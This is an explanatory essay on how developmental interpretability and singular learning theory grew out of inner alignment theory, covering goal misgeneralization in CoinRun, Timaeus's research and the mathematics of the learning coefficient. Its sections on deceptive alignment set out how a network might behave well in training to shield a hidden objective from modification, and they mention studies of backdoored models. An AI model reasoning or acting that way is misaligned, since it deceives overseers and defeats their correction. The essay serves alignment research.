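# Developmental interpretability and singular learning theory as successors to inner alignment theory

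## Which objective does training produce? The question inner alignment posed

Inner alignment is the problem of making a trained AI system pursue the objective its developers trained it on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the problem's name and much of its vocabulary. Training scores a system's behavior in the situations it meets during training, where many different objectives can produce the same behavior. The system's behavior reveals which objective it has only later, in situations where those objectives call for different actions.

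Inner alignment theory addressed this question mostly through informal argument. Developmental interpretability, a research programme begun in 2023, approaches it by studying how structure forms inside a network during training. Its mathematics comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that uses algebraic geometry.

### What training settles and what it leaves open

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on its training examples and low when it does well. They then lower the loss by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change with each parameter, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Each step is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and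 η for the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, which adds noise, but this stochastic version is usually called gradient descent too. The training distribution is the range of situations the examples come from and how often each occurs. In reinforcement learning, the network is a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, and training raises a reward instead of lowering a loss.

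A low training loss leaves much about a network undetermined. Levine (2026) recounts in *Math for AI Safety* that large networks can reach zero error even on examples with random labels, and that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. Such a network has a huge number of parameter settings that fit its training data but give different outputs on other inputs. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) stress in *You Are What You Eat* that these settings may solve the training problem in qualitatively different ways. A learning process's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one solution rather than others that fit the data equally well.

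Bayesian statistics offers a precise model of such a preference. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one parameter setting. It starts from a prior, φ(w), a distribution that expresses how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. After n examples, Bayes' rule reweights each setting by how well it predicted them, and the result is the posterior:

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w))

Here Lₙ is the average loss on the n examples, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. If two settings have equal loss, the exponential factors cancel and the prior alone decides between them. To compare two regions of parameter space, we integrate the same expression over each. A region where nearly optimal settings take up more volume therefore gets a larger share of the posterior, even if its best setting is no better than the other region's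 best. Gradient descent ends at a single point and applies no explicit prior, so whether it also tends to end in the regions with the larger share is a separate question.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of the problem comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran and dodged competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

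"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Its formal definition compares how probable the agent's path is under two explanations. One averages over agents that each pursue some reward function, and the other averages over policies with no goal. The goal has misgeneralized if the reward is low in the new situation and the path is, on average, more probable under the goal-directed explanation. The paper works out both averages explicitly in a small gridworld.

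Success rates alone are a poor guide to such an agent's goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later attempt to fix the problem, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline that switched at random among moving right, right and up, and right and down got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. The trained agent's better survival could plausibly explain the difference. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

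"Go right" is also a simplification. Langosco and colleagues favoured it over "go to the tall wall" only after further tests. They also found that the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, had learned a different proxy from its actor, which chooses actions. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see coins would have. Even in a network this small, "the objective" is a summary of several learned tendencies that may differ from one another.

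In this game, goal generalization improved greatly once only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. An independent replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that spreading the coins evenly over the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent cope with coins anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze task, where agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. All of these remedies require the developers to know which proxy they need to separate from the goal.

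Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for failures like "go right": training varied enough to produce robust abilities, and a proxy that tracks the reward in training but diverges from it later. Almost any realistic task meets both, so they conclude that the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias. In another of their maze experiments, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Position could not guide the choice, and the training reward had never distinguished colour from shape. The agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time, a bias that came from the learning process rather than the loss.

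### Learned optimizers and deceptive alignment

The 2019 theory predates these experiments and concerns the inside of the network. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search. Gradient descent does search, and they call it the base optimizer and its loss or reward the base objective. If the network it produces also runs a search, the network is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", the counterpart of "meta"), and the objective of that search is the mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, while outer alignment concerns the gap between the base objective and what the programmers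 wanted.

On the idealising assumption that the inner search is perfect, two lines capture the relation:

θ* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Training selects the parameters θ by how well the resulting policy π_θ scores on the base objective, so it acts on the mesa-objective only through the behaviour that objective produces. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight then behave identically, so a reward for lamplight scores them equally.

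The coin agent's behaviour fits the goal of going right. In the 2019 vocabulary, this is a behavioural objective, one that an observer infers from what the agent does. The theory also describes networks that search internally for ways to achieve a goal, and the experiment does not settle whether the coin agent does this.

Hubinger and colleagues gave several reasons to expect mismatches between the learned objective and the base objective. More objectives agree with the base objective in a given training environment than agree with it everywhere, and some of those that agree only in training are probably simpler to represent. Gradient descent also improves each part of a network given the current state of the other parts, so components that depend on few others tend to develop early. Pursuing a proxy takes less machinery than working out how the proxy relates to the true objective. They therefore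 expected networks to become competent at proxies first and, possibly, better aligned later.

The most serious case described in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is deceptive alignment. A network might come to model the base objective without adopting it, and perform well in training to protect a different objective from modification. The paper illustrates this with an agent that plays five rounds on a 3 × 3 grid. The base objective rewards reaching corner A, while the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. Gradient updates can follow only the first two rounds. If the agent goes to B in either of those rounds, an update replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three. An agent that knows the set-up therefore best serves its own objective by appearing aligned until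 training ends.

This requires that the network's objective extend across parameter updates, that the network have some model of the objective training selects for, and that it expect the threat of modification to pass. The remedy that worked for the coin then fails, because no placement of coins in training can separate a network whose objective is coins from one that collects them to serve a hidden objective. The hidden objective may also "crystallize". Once good behaviour no longer depends on the content of that objective, little in training changes it, apart from random drift and whatever pressure favours simpler or faster computation.

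### Arguments from simplicity and from path dependence

In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) treated the likelihood of deceptive alignment as a question about the inductive biases of machine learning, which he said nobody understood well. He assumed training so varied that any successful network must fully understand what its developers want, which rules out crude proxies such as "go right". Three types of network then remain, all of which behave the same in training. An internally aligned network has the intended objective written into its parameters. A corrigibly aligned network has a pointer to its own knowledge of what the developers want. A deceptively aligned network has some other long-term goal and pretends to have the intended one.

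Hubinger argued the case twice, once assuming low path dependence and once assuming high. Path dependence is low if separate training runs reach essentially the same solution whatever happens during training, and high if differences during training can lead runs with equal training performance to generalise differently.

He assumed that, under low path dependence, training selects the simplest solution, meaning the one whose parameters implement the algorithm with the shortest code. He divided that code into a world model, a search procedure and an objective, and assumed that the first two were the same length for every type of network. The internally aligned network has to encode the whole training objective, and the corrigibly aligned one a sufficiently exact pointer to it. The deceptive network has to encode only the simplest long-term goal available, and the length of that goal doesn't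 grow with the complexity of the training objective, so the deceptive network has the shortest code when the training objective is complicated enough.

A listener objected that the deceptive network should be larger, since it must represent its own goals and reason about training. Hubinger replied that it uses more computation when it runs but doesn't need longer code, because it works out the right behaviour from the world model that every type of network already has. This holds only if the deceptive network can find the training objective in its world model without extra code. If it also needs a pointer to the objective, it loses part of its advantage in code length over the corrigible network. Hubinger conceded that a bias towards fast computation would count against deception, but thought such a bias uncompetitive because, in the experiment he cited, the smallest networks able to fit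 the training data generalised worst.

Under high path dependence, the argument depends on whether the network gains accurate proxies or knowledge of the world first. It acquires rough proxies early, and perfecting them brings diminishing returns, so it probably learns about the world, including the training process, before the proxies are accurate. Its behaviour then doesn't reflect everything it has learned about what training rewards. A correct pointer to the training objective would close that gap only after many small corrections. Extending an existing proxy into a long-term goal closes it in one short change, because a network that plans ahead will then use its knowledge to do well in training.

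Hubinger concluded that deception was the more likely result in both worlds, but he could not estimate by how much. He expressed the aligned solution's disadvantage in bits, and thought that ten bits might be easy to overcome while ten thousand might require rebuilding the training process. The argument depends heavily on that number, but nobody could measure the code length of a trained network's algorithm, let alone the part that belongs to its objective. Hubinger also doubted that real networks divide neatly into three parts.

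The degree of path dependence was no easier to determine. In his talk, Hubinger cited evidence for high path dependence from copies of the language model BERT that generalised very differently after further training on the same data. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited grokking, in which a network learning arithmetic settles on an exact algorithm long after it has fitted its training examples. In a note to the talk, a listener reported that grokking stops without weight decay, an explicit penalty on large parameters, so the example may be evidence about the penalty as much as about training in general. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both plausible.

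A companion essay, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), defined path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. It broke this into eight properties, including how much runs differ, whether early internal structures survive, and how well an inspection halfway through predicts the final model. The essay conjectured, without proof, that the properties go together, though some could clearly occur without others. For example, runs might all end alike and still be predictable from their midpoint. The practical stakes are high because early inspection and correction work well if early structure persists, but a late reorganisation of the network could wipe out their results. In one of the essay's examples, an agent ends up with the wrong proxy in half of its runs, and the question is whether a researcher could pause training early and tell which kind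 of run it was.

Theorists still cannot predict which objective training will produce, even in a drastically simplified coin game. Levine reduces the game to one dimension, trains a two-layer network to imitate optimal play, and asks how likely the network is to go right rather than toward the coin when the two objectives conflict. For linear policies, a theorem shows that the answer depends on how the input is encoded, not on the random initialization. For networks of finite width, Levine listed the problem as open in September 2026, even at width two with a coin that never moves in training.

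A successor to these arguments would need a notion of simplicity that researchers can measure on an actual network, so that they could compare the values for "go right" and "reach the coin" and find out if the theory is wrong. Singular learning theory's candidate is the learning coefficient. The successor would also have to explain when an objective becomes fixed during training, whether anything measurable marks that moment, and how close to it developers can still change the result.

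## The 2023 proposal and its premises

Developmental interpretability grew out of a two-week summit on singular learning theory and alignment, held in Berkeley in June and July 2023. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) described the hope behind the event, which was that researchers who understood what happens during learning could steer it towards AI systems with desirable traits. Lin added that this understanding would not solve alignment on its own. About 140 people took part online and 40 in person, according to the organisers' later grant application on the charitable funding platform Manifund.

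The research idea came from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe had developed singular learning theory over two decades, and few people outside his circle had studied it. Murfet told Filan (2024) in *31*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had asked him whether the theory could help with alignment, and that he had at first said no. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment. By the middle of 2023 he had sketched how the theory might explain how structure grows in neural networks, by analogy with developmental biology.

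### Studying a network through its history

The proposal appeared on 12 July 2023 in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a blog post by Jesse Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden. They contrasted their approach with mechanistic interpretability, which usually analyzes a finished network. Researchers in that field look for features, the things a network represents, and for circuits, the groups of connected parts that compute with those features. Developmental interpretability would instead follow the network through training and explain each new piece of structure as it forms.

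The name refers to developmental biology, which explains a grown organism by the main steps of its development from an embryo. The authors also drew an analogy with logic. In one simple model of computation, a program corresponds exactly to a record of how it was built from basic parts by fixed rules. They hoped that a network's training history would similarly reveal part of the "program" it ends up running, although other learned knowledge would have to supply the content.

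Others had already proposed studying networks across training, and the authors credited Naomi Saphra with much the same idea. Saphra advised repeating any analysis of a finished network on checkpoints, which are copies saved earlier in training. Replying to a reader, Hoogland said the new agenda differed mainly in its emphasis on phase transitions as singular learning theory describes them.

### The four premises

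In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a system, as when water freezes. The case for organising the study of neural networks around such changes has four premises:

1. Enough of a network's structure forms in sudden transitions to organize its study around them.
2. Quantities from singular learning theory can detect these transitions.
3. Transitions in training are, or at least reflect, transitions of the posterior.
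4. Understanding them would reveal, and perhaps prevent, the formation of misaligned values or deceptiveness.

The authors called their claim about how much structure forms in transitions a "working hypothesis" and made testing it an immediate priority. They did not think all of a network's knowledge arises this way. Their two main examples were induction heads and a toy model of superposition. Induction heads are components that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in its text. The toy model is a tiny network that has to represent more features than it has dimensions. They also cited work on how the game-playing system AlphaZero acquires chess concepts and on image models that learn in steps. None of these examples concerned the goals a network pursues.

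They gave two further reasons for optimism, both from the physics of second-order phase transitions. Some measurable quantities diverge in such transitions, which should make them easy to spot. Very different physical systems also behave alike near these transitions, a property called universality, which suggested that different networks might develop the same internal structures. Three months later, however, in a comment on the founding announcement of Timaeus, the research organisation that took up the agenda, Murfet classified the posterior's transitions as first-order, meaning that the system jumps from one state to another. Physicists' results on divergence and universality apply to second-order transitions, so the posterior's transitions do not automatically share those properties. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether transitions in networks are easy to find and whether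 they recur from one network to the next.

For detection, the 2023 proposal suggested the learning coefficient, which measures how complex a solution is, and the singular fluctuation, which describes how much predictions vary across the posterior. Its authors expected both to be useful but said they did not yet know how to construct finer measures. Murfet told Filan that because researchers compute the local learning coefficient from samples of the posterior, the number should change if the posterior moves to a different region. But deriving the coefficient of a single model by hand could occupy a PhD student, and Murfet had been "extremely pessimistic" about estimating it for networks with a hundred million parameters.

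The link between training and the posterior is the only premise that the proposal explicitly calls a conjecture. In a Bayesian phase transition, the posterior shifts suddenly from one kind of solution to another as the amount of data grows. In training, researchers instead observe a dynamical transition, in which a single run of gradient descent lingers near one solution and then moves quickly to the next. The proposal acknowledges that physics has no notion of a phase transition in an individual particle, and that a training run resembles one particle more than a whole substance. It nonetheless conjectures that most of the changes reported as phase transitions in training are Bayesian phase transitions, on the grounds that the shape of the loss over all parameter settings influences both processes.

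This link had been verified by hand only in the toy model of superposition. Murfet later described a way to look for it elsewhere. When training moves from one solution to a second with lower loss, a matching Bayesian transition exists, given enough data, if the second solution also has a higher local learning coefficient. The posterior then favours the first, simpler solution when data are scarce and the second, more accurate one when data are plentiful. If the second solution were both simpler and more accurate, the posterior would not favour the first even when data were scarce. This test can find a matching Bayesian transition, but it cannot show whether gradient descent moved for the same reasons, which remains in dispute.

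### Where values and deceptiveness come in

The 2023 post describes two levels of benefit for alignment. The modest aim is to detect when structure changes during training, trace the change to a subset of the network's weights, and relate it to the structure already there, so that people who evaluate or dissect networks know when and where to look. Only in what the post calls the "ideal scenario" could developers prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities such as deceptiveness from forming, or stop training when they detected the transition. The post also lists detecting deception as one of several things that alignment proposals in general need from interpretability.

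Hoogland and colleagues gave no argument that values form in transitions. The other three premises could be true of a network that acquires its values gradually. In the coin game, for instance, an agent might learn to jump over enemies at an identifiable moment while its tendency to go right builds up slowly from the first levels.

Prevention also requires early warning. Mikhail Samin, a reader of the post, asked whether researchers could find the conditions for a transition before it happened. Murfet answered that training and test performance lag behind a transition. In the toy model, the learning coefficient seemed to show earlier that a change was under way, but he did not know whether this was early enough to catch new structure as it began to form. He guessed that the information needed to understand the structure is present at the transition itself. If so, researchers might understand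 a dangerous change too late to stop it.

The ambitious version nevertheless became the agenda's public rationale. Timaeus said in its October 2023 announcement that it hoped to build evaluation tools that prevent dangerous capabilities, values and behaviours from developing. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an outside survey of the field, also gives early intervention against deceptiveness or misaligned values as the reason for the work. Hoogland was more cautious in *38.2*, another AXRP episode (Filan, 2024). He hoped to determine "someday", with a better-developed theory, whether a model is planning a "treacherous turn", a sudden betrayal after a period of good behaviour.

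### Ways to fail and a plan to find out

The post included a list of the simplest ways in which the agenda could fail, under the name "Axes of Failure":

- **Too infrequent.** Only a small fraction of the important structures form in transitions. Induction heads might, for example, while almost everything else develops gradually.
- **Too frequent.** Some part of the network is almost always in transition, and researchers have no good way to pick out the changes that matter.
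- **Too large.** Many transitions involve most of the network and cannot be broken down, so each one requires interpreting the whole network again.
- **Too isolated.** Important structures do form in transitions, but nobody can combine the separate findings into an account of the finished network.

The proposal gives evidence only against transitions being too large. Networks can perform very well even when training is restricted to a very low-dimensional subspace of their parameters, and networks that classify inputs into k categories learn mostly within a slowly changing k-dimensional subspace. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because a single direction in parameter space can involve every weight. Pruning is better evidence that the changes are confined to identifiable parts, since it removes many of a network's weights with little loss of performance.

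All four failures concern how transitions are distributed and whether researchers can make sense of them. The list omits a further possibility that matters for inner alignment, which is that a network's objective might form outside the transitions, even if they are common, manageable and well understood.

Phase 1 of the plan was six months of "sanity checks". The researchers would finish their analysis of the toy model of superposition, repeat it for induction heads, and collect examples of other networks, from vision to code, already known to contain circuits. For each example they would use several measures, including training loss, test loss and the learning coefficient, to look for transitions, and would save checkpoints. They would then try to sort the weights at each transition into those that describe the network's state, those that control the change and those that are irrelevant.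 Finally, they would dissect the network at the checkpoints and compare the results with the structures found at the end of training. Phase 2 would develop finer measures.

In their grant application on Manifund, the researchers expected the six months to confirm the agenda was viable and to lead to concrete alignment techniques within two years. They also planned a confidential assessment of whether the work might speed up AI capabilities. They named no experiment on a network's goals, so even complete success in Phase 1 would have left the premise about values untested.

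### Are transitions the right thing to study?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented on the post by Hoogland and colleagues that he thought they had undersold their case. He argued that a network changes slowly between transitions, so anyone watching can see where its behaviour is heading and has time to respond. Extrapolation fails at a transition, which would make transitions the most important moments for safety even if most of the network's structure forms at other times.

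Wentworth called this version of the argument "hand-wavy". It depends on slow changes being visible from outside, but some of the changes that matter for inner alignment are not. The coin agent's behaviour in training does not show that it is coming to favour going right, however slowly this happens.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, objected to making transitions central at all. In a later review of the post, Kosoy called the agenda one of the most interesting in AI alignment, because it combines a powerful mathematical tool with experiments and tries to understand deep learning directly. But singular learning theory might explain how networks generalise even if they don't go through transitions. Kosoy thought generalisation should be the central focus, because any method for aligning an AI system has to generalise correctly from limited data, and developers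 need to know under what conditions it will. A sufficiently universal theory might also help to infer human values from behaviour, if human learning generalises in a similar way.

Kosoy identified two gaps in the theory. Exact Bayesian inference is intractable, so the theory would have to be extended to gradient descent or another tractable procedure. It would also have to explain what distinguishes neural networks from the many other singular models, in which multiple parameter settings give the same predictions. With both gaps filled, Kosoy wrote, it would be the theory for understanding deep learning, and perhaps learning in general.

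Kosoy's emphasis is closer to the question behind inner alignment theory. A record of transitions could show when the coin agent began to rely on the right-hand wall, but explaining why it relied on the wall instead of the coin requires a theory of generalization.

Another worry was that the transitions that matter might be too small to see, since the training loss of large language models usually falls smoothly, with few visible jumps. Murfet replied to readers of Timaeus's announcement that transitions probably come in many sizes. His example of a large one was the appearance of induction heads, which changes how a whole language model computes. He counted changes in how a network stores individual features as small transitions, which he knew from the toy model and expected in larger networks too. He compared the search for small transitions to probing matter at short distances, which takes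 more energy and better instruments. Researchers would begin with the large transitions and move to smaller ones as their methods improved.

He also described how this could go wrong. There might be a few large transitions that are easy to find even without new theory, then a wide gap in size, and then the transitions that matter for alignment, which are so small that finding them takes enormous computing power or much more sophisticated ideas. He said the major open problem was how small a transition researchers could find with a reasonable amount of computing.

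By May 2024, Murfet had a more specific explanation for the smooth loss curves. He told Filan that a large network learns many unrelated things at once. While one part is stuck on some structure, another may be steadily memorising the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling without a plateau. Transitions might still occur within particular parts of the network or for particular kinds of data. To look for them, his group was freezing all the weights except those of one component and measuring that component's learning coefficient. Researchers using this method still have to choose where to look, and nobody knows which component would hold an objective.

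### How Timaeus judged its first results

Hoogland, van Wingerden and Gietelink Oldenziel launched Timaeus to carry out the plan. According to Manifund, Timaeus received its initial funding of $143,000 in August 2023. Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper on learned optimization, was one of the four main funders and also became an adviser. In the October 2023 announcement, the founders said the strongest criticism of their agenda was that, although transitions exist, nobody yet knew how common they were or whether they made a good target for alignment. Timaeus merged into the organisation Resolution in 2026.

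Timaeus published its first assessment in February 2024, organised around two uncertainties. One was whether singular learning theory is useful for deep learning. The main result on this question was that researchers could accurately estimate the local learning coefficient in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. These networks only multiply matrices, and the estimates can be checked against exact values from theory. Murfet warned in May that these networks are also less degenerate than ordinary ones, so the result does not show that estimates for language models are accurate. He trusted changes in the estimate more than its absolute value.

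The other uncertainty was whether structure forms in phase transitions. Timaeus found that it does in the toy model of superposition. In two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, its researchers found changes that were consistent with Bayesian transitions but not necessarily fast in training steps, so they began to speak of "developmental stages". They still did not expect all structure to form in such stages, but they now expected that enough of it would for the approach to be viable, and they declared the agenda's "basic premises" validated.

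That verdict fits a revised premise better than the original, which concerned sudden transitions. The revision also weakens Wentworth's argument, since a slow stage gives people more time to react, but only if they are measuring the right thing. Murfet's assessment was more guarded than the official update. He told Filan that the 2023 plan had been "quite a speculative proposal" and had since become much less so, but that it was still unclear whether phases and transitions matter in very large models.

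None of the February results concerned values or deceptiveness. The update announced new lines of research, including the "geometry of program synthesis", a study of inductive biases. Timaeus expected this work, not developmental interpretability, to improve the theoretical understanding of goal-directedness and power-seeking.

Timaeus' mid-2024 funding application, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, stated that the effort to establish the agenda's viability had "succeeded". It also acknowledged that larger models do not show the same sharp transitions as small ones. In some of their training stages, the loss barely moves while the learning coefficient falls substantially. This supports the claim that the theory's measures can reveal changes that are not visible in the loss, but it is also evidence against the idea that models develop in abrupt jumps.

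By November, Hoogland was describing developmental interpretability to Filan as one part of a wider programme. Researchers could also study how the geometry around a network at a single moment changes when the data change, which might reveal something about its behaviour in new situations. This brought the programme closer to what Kosoy wanted to emphasise. Hoogland added that much of the work was still testing how far predictions from the Bayesian setting carry over to gradient descent.

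Timaeus reported in its review of 2024, published in February 2025, that its methods now ran on models with billions of parameters. A few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements even for large models, which removed Timaeus's main practical worry. Consistent measurements can still share an error, so this does not settle Murfet's doubt about their accuracy. Timaeus considered the theory's basic predictions verified but wrote that this did not yet establish a benefit for safety.

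Timaeus's 2024 funding application included one project aimed directly at deceptive alignment. It built on experiments in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a language model a hidden harmful behaviour and then tried to train it away. The model instead learned to show the behaviour under narrower conditions, and they suggested that gradient descent might favour this change because it was simpler than removing the behaviour. Timaeus planned to test this idea by measuring the learning coefficients of parts of such a model. It asked for $670,000 for four projects and received $80,680. When Hoogland closed the grant in August 2026, he reported that the conceptual part of the deceptive alignment project had gone into a position paper and that the applied part continued in research on biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training.

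## The learning coefficient and the trade-off between accuracy and complexity

Most of the experiments that Timaeus planned rely on the learning coefficient λ, a number that measures how complex a solution is. λ is smaller when the network's parameters can vary more freely near the solution without raising the loss much. For a Bayesian learner, λ also determines how much less accurate a simpler solution can be and still have most of the posterior probability.

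### Why counting parameters fails

Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by its number of parameters. This works for regular models, in which different parameter settings always give different predictions and every small change to the parameters has a first-order effect on the predictions. The second condition means that the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly predictions respond to small parameter changes in each direction, is positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular.

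Neural networks fail both conditions. The smallest deep network multiplies its input x by one parameter, a, and then by another, b, so its output is abx. If the correct output is always x, every pair with ab = 1 is optimal, including (1, 1) and (2, ½), and these pairs form curves along which the loss is constant. If the correct output is always 0, the optimal pairs form the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin, where changing either parameter alone does not change the output.

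Larger networks have this freedom, or degeneracy, in many more directions. Levine gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros, which lets the corresponding row of the matrix before it take any values without affecting the output. In networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, doubling the weights and biases that feed a layer and halving the weights leading out of it also leaves the output unchanged.

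Extra parameters may add only to the degeneracy. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, used an exact formula to compute λ for randomly generated deep linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers. Extra layers of matrix multiplication do not let such networks compute new kinds of function. λ fell as the networks got deeper, even though they had more parameters.

### Measuring complexity by volume

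Let w* be a parameter setting with the lowest expected loss in its neighbourhood, and take a ball around it that contains no better setting. V(ε) is the volume of the part of the ball where the loss exceeds L(w*) by less than a tolerance ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) of w*, the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. Watanabe found this form for whole parameter spaces, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single solution. When λ is large, the volume shrinks quickly. A small change to the parameters is then more likely to alter the loss substantially, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

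For L = w², the loss is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the exponent λ is 1/2. For L = w⁴, the interval is |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

The network abx has loss L = a²b², up to a constant factor, when the correct output is always 0. Suppose a and b each range from −1 to 1. The loss is below ε when |ab| < √ε. This region includes the strip |a| < √ε, which has area 4√ε. For each a outside the strip, b can vary over an interval of length 2√ε/|a|, and integrating these lengths over a gives an area of 2√ε · log(1/ε). The exponent of ε is 1/2, the same as for w², although there are two parameters. The factor log(1/ε) makes the multiplicity 2.

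| Loss | Parameters | Volume with loss below ε | λ | m | Volume at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.02 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| a² + b² | 2 | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| a²b² | 2 | 2ε^(1/2) · (2 + log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.22 |

A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1, as the rows for w² and a² + b² illustrate. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 and often much less. It also depends on the data, because the data determine which parameter settings are optimal.

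For more complicated losses, algebraic geometers use a resolution of singularities, a change of coordinates that turns the excess loss into a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), possibly times a positive factor. The change also stretches volume by a factor proportional to u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d). λ is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that share it. The loss a²b² already has this form, and both its ratios are 1/2. For a² + b², substituting a = u and b = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and stretches area by |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Nobody can carry out this calculation for a large nonlinear network.

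λ also has a meaning in bits. The smaller the near-optimal region is, the more bits it takes to specify its place within the ball, and each halving of an already small tolerance adds about λ bits.

A larger ball can give a lower learning coefficient, because it may include other solutions that are equally good but more degenerate. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that the learning coefficient of a region is the smallest of the local coefficients in it.

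### Watanabe's free energy formula

A region's share of the posterior is proportional to its evidence, the integral of φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)) over the region. The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the evidence, so the region with the lowest free energy has the largest share. Watanabe's formula says how the free energy grows with the number of examples n:

Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Oₚ(1)

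Here w₀ is an optimal parameter setting, log is the natural logarithm, and Oₚ(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The first term measures how badly the best setting fits the data. The second penalizes complexity. In a regular model it equals (d/2) log n, so each parameter adds half of log n, while in a singular model λ replaces d/2.

A rough argument shows where the penalty comes from. If a setting's loss exceeds the minimum by K, its weight in the integral is multiplied by about exp(−nK). Only settings with K of about 1/n or less keep much weight, and their volume is about c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). The evidence is therefore roughly exp(−n Lₙ(w₀)) times this volume, and taking minus its logarithm gives the formula.

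The exact result holds under conditions that Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, set out in full:

- The examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The parameters range over a closed and bounded set whose boundary analytic functions describe. (An analytic function is one that a power series reproduces near every point.)
- The prior is positive and sufficiently smooth.
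- The log-probability that the model gives an example is an analytic function of the parameters, with some bounds on its size.
- The model has "relatively finite variance". Compare the log-probabilities that an example receives from an optimal setting and from another setting w. The average squared difference must be at most a constant times the excess loss of w.

The variance condition implies that all optimal settings make the same predictions on the training distribution. It holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data. ReLU networks generally violate the analyticity condition because a ReLU has a kink at zero. The formula can still hold where these conditions fail, but the theorem does not guarantee it. In reinforcement learning, even the first condition is doubtful, since an agent's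 actions affect which examples it sees.

The formula also applies to the neighbourhood of a single solution, with the LLC in place of λ, provided that no equally good solution nearby is more degenerate.

The same coefficient governs how well a Bayesian learner predicts. If the model can represent the true distribution, its expected error on a new example is about λ/n, so halving λ reduces the error as much as doubling the data. This result covers only new examples from the training distribution, so it does not predict what an agent will do once the coin has moved.

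### When the simpler solution wins

Suppose one region surrounds a simple solution u, and another surrounds a more accurate but more complex solution v. Let Δloss be how much higher the loss of u is, and Δλ how much higher the LLC of v is. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues subtract the two free energies and assume that the lower-order terms cancel:

log (share of u / share of v) ≈ Δλ · log n − Δloss · n

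The left side is the log-odds in favour of the simple solution. It is positive as long as

n / log n < Δλ / Δloss

The penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with log n, so the more accurate solution must eventually have the lower total penalty.

If Δλ = 10 and Δloss = 0.01, the right side of the inequality is 1,000, which n / log n reaches near n = 9,100.

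| n | Δλ · log n | Δloss · n | Log-odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69.1 | 10 | +59.1 |
| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 115.1 | 1,000 | −884.9 |

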